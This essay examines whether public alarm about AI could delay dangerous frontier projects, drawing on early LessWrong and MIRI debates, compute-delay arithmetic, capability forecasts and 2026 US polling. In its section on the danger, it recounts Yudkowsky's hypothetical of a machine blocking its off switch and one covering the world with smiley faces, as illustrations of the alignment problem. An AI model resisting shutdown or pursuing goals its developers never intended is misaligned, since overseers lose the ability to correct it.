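# Could public concern about AI delay dangerous projects without costing goodwill needed later?

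## Where the question came from and what it asks

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and also the work of building them. Some people who study or build these models think that a later generation could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Some of them want the public to be much more worried, because public concern might slow the work down. Others fear the same catastrophe but expect that a campaign to raise concern would gain very little time and lose them the trust of researchers, companies and governments whose help they will need later. Their disagreement is mostly about strategy, and it began more than a decade before the current models existed.

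### The danger, and why slowness looks like a remedy

The technical worry depends on the difference between what a machine knows and what it aims at. Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard discussed it for three months in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine able to do roughly the whole range of human mental work. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser agreed but didn't think this helped, since a machine can know exactly what people want and have no reason to act on it. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources, including resources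 that people need to live.

MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave two illustrations in a conversation in October 2013 (transcript in MIRI 2014). In the first, a system can make people happy only by making them smile, and its programmers watch it do well ten thousand times. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and it covers the world with smiley faces. In the second, a machine's goal is to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks. The stack will be shorter if someone turns the machine off, so it has a reason to put a hand in front of the off switch. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who were also present, found the smiley faces implausible. A system would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile at all, they argued, and it seemed strange for the same system to have so crude a goal. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers had seen only the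 system's behaviour and never knew its goal.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody yet has a technical method that would make AI much more capable than people safe to build and run, and opinions differ widely on how bad that is. Katja Grace (2022) reports in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%. Hibbard worried more that a few rich and powerful people would own an obedient machine and use it to dominate everyone else, which alignment research alone would not prevent.

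Alignment research and work to make models more capable are happening at the same time, and nothing guarantees that alignment will finish first. An obvious thing to try is holding back the capabilities work. A pause would halt some defined class of AI development for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Pacing would slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Grace also counts moving people and money from risky lines of research into safer ones. One possible route to any of these is an alarm campaign, an organised effort to make the public more worried about AI research through letters, books, advertising, lobbying or protest. Such a campaign might use up goodwill, meaning the readiness of researchers, companies, officials or the public to listen to and cooperate with people who warn about AI.

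### The argument on LessWrong, 2010–2013

Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where Yudkowsky was the best-known writer. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a graduate student in mathematics complained that Yudkowsky was putting clever people off. Most people the student had met who knew of Yudkowsky disbelieved some of his claims, especially those that seemed to give his own work unique importance, and had come to take the whole subject of threats to human survival less seriously. The student argued that a speaker without credibility leaves listeners less willing to think about the risk than they were before, even if the claims are true. The student suspected that donations to the Singularity Institute were making things worse on balance, while Carl Shulman, another participant in these debates, thought the institute's net effect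 was positive. The evidence came from one person's acquaintances, and in 2014 the same writer added a note saying that the post rested on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and an alarm campaign would face it on a much larger scale.

The case for delay was more explicit in Wei Dai's *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* (2012). Dai disliked the phrase "AI risk" because it let each researcher reply that his own project had little chance of destroying the Earth. The trouble, for Dai, was steady progress. Any advance that does nothing for safety, but brings nearer the date by which someone must have solved it, does harm. When a reader asked what a researcher who accepted this would do next, Dai listed things that the worried themselves could do:

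- persuade more AI researchers to lend credibility to the argument against AI progress
- talk the most promising researchers, especially young ones, into other careers
- hire the most promising ones to work in secret
- use the argument on funding agencies and policy makers
- publicise the argument enough that promising people never enter the field

The reader pointed out that this missed the question. AI research rewards impressive demonstrations, so anyone who steers away from them ends up in a lesser job, with less influence over the next generation of students. Researchers who were convinced needed a way to act on that conviction without ending their careers. Another commenter thought the pitch would seem hypocritical coming from people who hoped to develop the technology themselves. Dai also conceded that there was no natural place to draw the line, since the same argument applies to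 computer hardware, and that anyone criticized could ask why they had been singled out. Dai did not expect to stop AI, and would "just hope to slow it down some".

Muehlhauser and Hibbard disagreed about politics that same spring. Hibbard wanted a popular movement, like those for the environment, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control, to make AI benefit everyone. He thought slowing AI was impossible because businesses, investors, politicians, armies and medical researchers all had strong reasons to push ahead. Muehlhauser thought it was hard but possible, though he doubted that an educated public would make wise decisions about AI. He hoped instead that a handful of key AI researchers would have a change of heart like that of Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, or Leo Szilard, who turned from physics to biology. This might delay crucial insights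 by years or decades. The idea made some sense while a select few people did the most promising work, as Muehlhauser believed they did, but it is much harder to apply to an industry. He also suggested getting governments to treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but recognized that this might set off an arms race and speed up AI development.

So neither of them was proposing to use public concern to cause the delay, but readers on LessWrong did raise the idea. In the comments on Muehlhauser's June 2012 post, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, one reader suggested trying to sway public opinion directly. Another wondered whether hostile public opinion would do much more than drive the research underground or make researchers more guarded.

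*MIRI strategy*, a 2013 post, made a fuller argument that MIRI should make a non-technical pamphlet or video its top priority. It argued that a convincing case for worry might reach a million people, whereas proving a new theorem yields only one theorem. Muehlhauser answered that MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet and "it accomplished nothing". He guessed that a thousand leaflets about wells in Africa might move five people to useful action, and that it would take a hundred thousand leaflets about AI to do the same. He may well be right about finding recruits for difficult research, which MIRI wanted at the time. But his answer is weak evidence about voters, who can support a restriction without being able to work on alignment.

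Other replies came closer to the present dispute. One commenter feared that if groups like Greenpeace took up the cause, a bright student at MIT would first hear of the danger from a Luddite and decide that he was smart enough to build AI safely. The commenter thought that people who call all genetically modified food poison had similarly driven self-described sceptics to defend all genetic engineering. The same commenter observed that the US Environmental Protection Agency under Obama did well at limiting mercury pollution, which caused little public conflict, but badly at limiting carbon dioxide, which was widely fought over. Cutting carbon is also far more expensive, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. A supporter of publicity argued that widespread worry would force universities to address the problem and push companies such as Google to show what precautions they were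 taking. Another reader worried most that people would overreact and then dismiss the problem in a backlash, which would be far worse than if it had stayed obscure.

### What MIRI's strategists said in October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three outsiders to discuss MIRI's strategy. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral biophysicist there. They argued about whether safety has to be built into a system from the start, whether academics could help, and whether MIRI had chosen the right research problems. In the 62 pages of transcript, nobody proposed frightening the public or asked how doing so would affect relations with AI researchers. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the record,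 partly for privacy, so something may have been left out.

Delay came up only in passing. While discussing a type of system that Yudkowsky thought would take an extra fifty years to develop, Muehlhauser remarked that various approaches would open up "if we get to convince the whole world to stop building AI". Amodei recalled hearing from Yudkowsky that reforms to make science more honest might be harmful because they would speed up AI and leave less time to make it friendly (MIRI's word for roughly what people now call aligned). Yudkowsky said that this was a harder case to make for scientific debates in particular. Karnofsky came closest to a policy of restraint when he said that people had sometimes agreed not to do certain things with a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, and that governments had often taken control of it.

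They did disagree openly about whether anyone would listen. Karnofsky thought the best path was to convince mainstream AI researchers that the danger was real, and to get them both to be careful and to work on it. He expected powerful people to be persuaded fairly easily once someone mentioned national security. Yudkowsky did not expect this. He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to grasp, starting with asteroids, then global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI, and thought governments understood nothing harder than biotechnology. Amodei replied that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Throughout the discussion, they talked about AI researchers as people to recruit or persuade, and no one raised the possibility that MIRI might have the researchers' goodwill and might lose it by asking for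 delay.

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) recounts that the institute began in 2000 aiming to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, turned to alignment around 2003, and put technical research first from 2013. Its outreach went better than the pamphlet had suggested, and did not require asking anyone to slow down. A year after the strategy meeting, *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) credited the institute with attention or endorsement from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and noted that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which drew partly on MIRI's ideas, was a bestseller.

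### The taboo on slowing AI

For years after that, actively slowing AI was almost unmentionable among the people who worried about it most. Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, agreed with another writer who called it a "quasi-taboo". It was respectable to avoid speeding AI up and to plan for coordination later, but people in her circle dismissed or dropped the idea of trying to slow it now. She allowed that other parts of the community might differ.

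Fear of losing goodwill was a large part of the reluctance to slow AI down. Grace summarised the reasons that the blogger Scott Alexander had collected: pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, a worldwide agreement would be extremely difficult to reach, and campaigning would betray the safety community's friends at AI companies, whose friendship kept safety on the agenda there. She also quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases, and expected AI researchers to conclude that safety people were "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Some thought that any delay would just mean dying a few years later. Grace also suspected motives that people were less ready to defend. She thought that lovers of technology hated to find themselves on the Luddite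 side, that some people hoped to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring, and that the words "slow down AI" made people think of sabotage.

Her essay of 22 December 2022 answered these reasons one by one. She repeatedly objected to a double standard, in which people who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence dismissed persuading other people as too ambitious. She thought they also tended to treat a delay that could not last forever as no delay, and a rule that would miss some projects as worthless. The options she listed were fairly mundane: agreeing on precautions at the companies, publishing fewer useful results, limiting computing power, going on television, and making dangerous research a matter of shame. She used simple game models to question whether AI development is an arms race, and denied that asking researchers for caution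 betrays them.

Grace also doubted that economic forces are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed what mould does to bacteria in 1928, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The example is striking, but frontier AI has a rich industry behind it, which penicillin lacked in 1930. Grace tentatively favoured trying to slow AI, but she held firmly only that the idea deserved real thought. This left open whether any particular campaign would work.

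The taboo did not last. By 2024 MIRI was putting policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research, and its stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for laws to pace the leading companies but opposed a general pause. None of the three main proposals in the US Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law by December 2026, the news outlet Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

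### The four premises

The case for an alarm campaign as a way to gain time depends on all of the following claims being true. The claims are connected, since a campaign that gains only a few months is worthwhile only if it loses little goodwill.

The first premise is that public concern can delay frontier AI long enough to matter. This means net delay, which is how much later a dangerous capability arrives after subtracting any catching up and any speeding up that the campaign causes. The premise fails if worry never turns into laws or company decisions, if developers catch up as soon as a restriction ends, or if governments conclude from the alarm that AI is worth racing for.

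The second premise is that the delay falls on the dangerous projects. This would be false if the campaign mostly held back careful companies, countries with a free press, or harmless uses of AI, while the most reckless developers carried on as before.

The third premise is that the time is worth having even without a technical solution. Grace expected a year or two to bring more safety research, changes in international politics, and a chance for the public to come to support further years of delay. The premise would fail if little of that happened, if the same months would do far more good at a later stage, or if the benefits that people had to wait for outweighed the added safety.

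Premise 4 is that the campaign does not use up goodwill worth more than the time it gains. The premise allows for some loss, and losing goodwill that nobody would ever have used does no harm. It would fail only if researchers stopped listening, companies refused to deal with safety advocates, or the public dismissed a later, better-founded warning, and if the help lost that way would have reduced the danger more than the delay did.

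## How long a delay is, and when it matters

Protests that hold up a new data centre for a year may not delay any AI capability. The effect depends on what the company would have done with the computers. If it wanted them mainly to serve customers, or can rent others in the meantime, its next model may appear on the day it would have appeared anyway. Similarly, a new law delays nothing if no company was about to do what it forbids. Blocking a law that would have helped the industry delays AI only by as much as that law would have sped it up.

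The date that matters is when somebody first builds an AI that can do a particular dangerous thing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing similarly, as controlling when developers in a given country reach a specified level of capability. (They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*.) It also helps to state a delay in weeks or years instead of as a share of progress because, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each unit always means the same amount of change.

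Limiting one ingredient of a model may not limit its capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that the leading companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that this measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's index of overall capability, 137 to 149. A limit on pretraining loss alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

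### One company, the frontier, and catching up

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If a rival would have reached the same capability two weeks after Anthropic and carries on as before, delaying Anthropic alone delays that capability by only two weeks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that several leading companies were probably only a few months apart, so none of them could delay the frontier by much on its own.

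A delay can be longer than the gap to the next rival, though, because followers learn from leaders. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train on and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. A Chinese company that caught up with a slowed American frontier would still have far less computing power to push it further.

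Gross delay is how far behind schedule a project is when the restriction ends, before anything is subtracted to get the net delay. If a restriction holds a dangerous capability back by six months and its developers then make up four, the net delay is two months. If the alarm that led to the restriction also persuades a government to fund a crash programme that brings the capability forward by three months, the capability arrives a month sooner than it would have without the campaign.

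Most of the disagreement about catching up concerns overhang, the unused hardware and ideas that pile up during a slowdown. Suppose governments forbid training runs above a certain size for a year. Chip factories keep working, and researchers keep finding better methods on small models. When the ban ends, a company can use a year's worth of new chips and methods at once, and may end up with nearly the model it would have had without the ban. People would also have had less practice with intermediate models. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a "blunder" to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed as conditions change. Grace came across a similar opinion in 2022, that speeding up now might force slower progress later.

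But a restriction can also slow the buildup of overhang. Companies buy chips because they expect to sell better models, so a long ban would probably shrink their orders. New ideas also need testing, and many help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one design improves efficiency by a tenth in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers confined to small runs might well discard it. AI models now do some of the research too, so a company that cannot build its next model has weaker AI help for the following year's research. Overhang can therefore cancel part of a delay, but how much depends on what the restriction stops.

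### A simple estimate

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a restriction removes a fraction f of the available computing power once, and effective compute then goes on growing by a factor of g each year. After T years it will be (1 − f) × g^T times its level before the cut. Developers are back where they started when

(1 − f) × g^T = 1, and therefore T = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g).

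Growth continues at its old rate, so every later milestone is also T years late. If the cut is one fifth and effective compute grows sixfold a year, the delay is 0.223 / 1.792 = 0.125 years, or about six and a half weeks.

The sixfold figure is Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress alone. They used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place the models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs, they measured how much capability rose with computing power in three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which used one method at several sizes. On average, multiplying computing power by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units of capability. Among the best models, capability at a fixed amount of computing power rose by 0.297 units a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell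 by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

This number is very uncertain. Two of the families implied about fivefold and fourfold progress a year, the third implied about twentyfold, and the full range was one to fifty. A cut of one fifth delays developers by three weeks if progress is fiftyfold and by a little over eight weeks if it is fourfold. At a factor of one, algorithms don't improve, so developers never make up the loss without new hardware. Ho and colleagues also assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale. If some methods work much better in large runs, as in Davidson's example, a deep cut would also make algorithms less efficient and cause a longer delay than the formula gives.

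New hardware shortens the delay. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year from all causes, which by the same conversion means effective compute was growing about 26-fold a year. Algorithms account for roughly sixfold of that, which leaves a little over fourfold from bigger training runs. If hardware keeps growing at that rate after the cut and algorithms keep improving, developers make up the lost fifth in three and a half weeks.

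Kaplan's figures suggest that hardware in the final training run now matters less than this. He writes that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. He also writes that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. Laws in California and New York use the same figure to define frontier models. The day after the post appeared, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring computing power. Another commenter replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. Either way, a restriction that applied only above that level might cause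 very little delay.

Kaplan also describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which lengthens the delay. Companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, so a cut also slows the discovery of better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. If "progress" means the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, a fifth less computing power for research slows it by about 10%, since 0.8^0.45 is roughly 0.90. A capability that was a year away then arrives nearly thirteen weeks late instead of six and a half, and each additional year away adds more than five weeks to the delay. If AI did all the research labour using the same computers,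 that labour would also fall by a fifth, and the delay would be about 21 weeks.

The table shows how much these assumptions change the result. The last column is for a capability that would otherwise have been a year away.

| One-off cut in computing power | Algorithms alone (g = 6) | Algorithms and hardware (g = 26) | Algorithms alone, with research slowed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 13 weeks |
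| 50% | 4.6 months | 2.5 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 8.5 months | over 5 years |

The bottom right figure comes from applying the model far beyond the range supported by evidence. The smaller cuts are more believable, but even for those, the assumption about research matters more than whether hardware grows.

The same arithmetic gives an estimate of overhang. If algorithmic research stops completely for a year while hardware grows as usual, the extra hardware will have made up part of the lost ground by the time research resumes, and the net delay is about six and a half months. If chip orders stop as well, the net delay is the full year. If the rule forbids only the largest training runs, and both chips and algorithms keep improving, most of the year's delay is lost.

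A company that loses computing power can also choose which work to cut. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a developer that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers, and leaves 7% idle. If it lost a fifth of its machines, it could give up the idle ones and turn away some customers instead of cutting research. Larsen and Dean would therefore limit capabilities research directly. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15% of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. The simple formula gives just under ten months for a cut from 64% to 15%. This is only a loose check, because slower research would lengthen the delay and AI that speeds up research would shorten it.

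Another kind of rule would let companies use only models above a certain age, such as six months, for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap on computing power to slow progress immediately and an age rule to slow it more over the long term. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two.

### When dangerous capabilities might arrive

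The formula treats growth as steady, which it hasn't been. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024 as it had before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a sharper jump at Anthropic in early 2026. The company's best score rose by about eight points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken about six months. When progress is twice as fast, a given cut in computing power gains half as much time.

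AI may itself be causing some of the recent acceleration. The independent evaluator METR studied this inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

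This estimate was the biggest single reason for the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days later. Their main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

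They reached these dates by several methods:

- continuing the recent rate of progress in a straight line, which gives July or September 2027
- continuing the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does, which gives late 2027
- continuing the growth in how much faster researchers report working with AI, which gives mid-2028
- running their full model with only those trajectories that match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027

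That is a spread of well over a year, and much of the evidence comes from a single company. The group's dates have also moved a lot. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August he was the most aggressive of the forecasters but still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

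Others interpret the same acceleration differently. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power for research as AI made its researchers more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at each company separately. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later.

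This is a strong alternative explanation because it relies only on an effect that had already happened elsewhere, though it doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI assistance. If nostalgebraist is mostly right, the speed-up was a one-time gain rather than the start of a feedback loop, and dangerous capabilities could be years further away than the November forecasts suggest. Campaigners have to plan for both a one-time gain and a feedback loop.

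### Weeks, months and years

A delay of six and a half weeks adds an eighth to the remaining time if a superhuman AI researcher is a year away, and about 2.5% if it is five years away. The forecasts are uncertain by far more than six and a half weeks, but whichever date is right, the capability still arrives that much later than it would have. If the sceptics are right because progress is slower than it looks, the same cut gains more time.

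A delay of a few weeks leaves time for little, though it may be enough to fix a known security weakness or finish an evaluation already under way. Six weeks might help Anthropic in that way. Outsiders probably wouldn't notice so short a delay, so a campaign could gain a month and never know it. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method took two to three months to detect a doubling in the pace of progress, and on average it raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed.

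Legislation usually takes longer. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, was introduced in January 2025, became law that September and took effect in January 2026. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024, with most of its requirements applying later. A three-month delay would therefore help mainly with a law that was close to passing. A bill introduced in December 2026 that moved as fast as California's would take effect at the end of 2027, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to exist by then. With a one-year delay, the law would take effect well before such a system existed.

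A year's delay is not enough for people who want the risk to be very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary, which is far longer than the American lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement. Larsen and Dean also expect the year gained from their cap to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. A few months could still be valuable if they came at the right moment or let people finish something specific.

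A year is a reasonable benchmark for the first premise, since a new law would take at least about that long to go from proposal to effect. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and hardware doesn't grow, a single cut would have to remove five sixths of all computing power to cause a year's delay. If research slows as in Tadepalli's model, and the capability was a year away before the cut, removing a little over half would be enough.

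## What public concern has delayed in AI since 2023

In a September 2026 poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September.

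Many also say they worry about extinction. In the September poll behind Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of 1,202 adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". This question is easy to say yes to, since somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned. YouGov asked a harder question, about whether a technology will cause the end of the human race, without naming AI, and only 41% were concerned.

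Because wording matters so much, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that used random samples. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but by very different margins. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option, equally concerned and excited. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives. More harm was expected by 55%, and more good by 34%. Quinnipiac offered no middle option, so some of those who answered "more good" were probably indifferent.

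People mostly want AI to slow down, not stop. When Quinnipiac's September poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. The poll also found 86% support for making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a similar result the same month. But the public's fears differ from those of most people who run alarm campaigns. Asked which worried them more, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose people using AI to do harm, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

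All of this is about the United States. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports Gallup figures showing that more people feel positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries. American opinion has unusual influence because so many frontier developers are American, but a campaign that relies on it may find much less support elsewhere.

### Worry that rarely decides a vote

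Salience is how much an issue affects what people do and how they vote, as distinct from what they tell pollsters. AI looks much weaker on this measure. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country and 4% put it first or second. The cost of living got 46%. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, 6% listed AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as important. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that shortly before the midterm elections, voters prioritized the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

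AI can be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion and still be a small one. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports research by the polling firm Blue Rose Research in which AI outranked all three. In Echelon's poll, AI got 4%, which already put it ahead of abortion at 2% and close to the environment at 6%.

Data centres are the exception. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that politicians of both parties had changed their positions on them. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and his Republican opponent each ran advertisements attacking the other's past support for building them. In a poll of the state's voters, 56% approved of Shapiro overall but only 24% approved of his handling of data centres. Ratings that low make politicians act, and nothing comparable exists for dangerous AI research.

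### What changed people's minds

The largest recorded rise in public concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of adults more concerned than excited went from 38% to 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. It had been 37% in 2021. The 2022 survey took place in December, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next one the following summer. In between, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, OpenAI released GPT-4, and prominent scientists signed public warnings. Pew's figures don't show how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from the product. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, through three years of letters, books and protests.

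Incidents haven't obviously raised public concern. Quinnipiac ran a poll in September 2026, after what it described as recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. A question about daily life may miss a change in what people think about extinction. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* puts that share at 63% in February 2026, almost the same as AP-NORC's figure in September, although Pew also let people say they were unsure. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* describes a faster change that September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

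The evidence that everyday experience with AI has raised concern is somewhat better. Semafor reports that attitudes in the yearly Bentley-Gallup survey improved for two years, then worsened in 2026 as AI spread through businesses and classrooms. Nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Young adults changed most. According to Gallup, the share of those under 30 who held this view rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, and familiarity with AI rose over the same period. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried about technology making their job obsolete, seven points more than the year before. These trends don't prove that experience with AI causes concern, and Navigator Research found that people who use AI are more supportive of building data centres locally than people who don't.

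The cleanest comparison comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which repeated its questions over a few months of 2026. Opposition to a data centre in the respondent's own area rose by 12 points to 61%, but views on regulation and expectations of how AI would affect the country hardly changed.

If more than half the country is already worried about AI, getting those people to care enough to act may be more useful than persuading the rest. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a LessWrong essay, calls low salience the bottleneck and recommends talking about job loss, surveillance and decisions made by algorithms because most people feel these more strongly than extinction. This would probably raise salience, but it is much less certain to direct the resulting anger at frontier research.

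### From worry to delay

Public concern can delay AI projects most directly through laws. Legislators can forbid a kind of training or make a developer wait for permission. Even a paperwork requirement can cause a long delay if work has to stop until it is met. By one estimate, US federal agencies took 3.4 years on average to complete the environmental assessments that large construction projects need. Local officials can also refuse planning permission for a data centre. Investors can withhold money, talented people can choose other careers, and a company might hold back a model to protect its reputation.

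*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argues that public opinion is better at blocking policies than at getting them passed, citing the first Trump administration's failed attempt to repeal Obamacare. On this view, not every restriction needs to pass, because a company has reason to be careful in advance if it thinks an ambitious attorney general or city councillor might build a reputation by attacking AI. The essay also suggests that employees are more likely to expose wrongdoing when they expect the public to support them. These effects seem real, but it's hard to estimate how many weeks of delay any of them has caused.

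Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, expected stigma to be far more powerful than regulation. In May 2023 he argued that people treat whatever hurts them as evil, and that job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence could turn them against the whole industry. AI researchers are used to admiration, and he thought many would move to computer games or cybersecurity, where the pay is also good, if their families and friends became ashamed of them. He expected investors to treat AI like tobacco or weapons, and a large company that owned an AI laboratory to want to get rid of it before the stigma spread. Landlords, banks, law firms and chip suppliers might refuse to deal with the industry.

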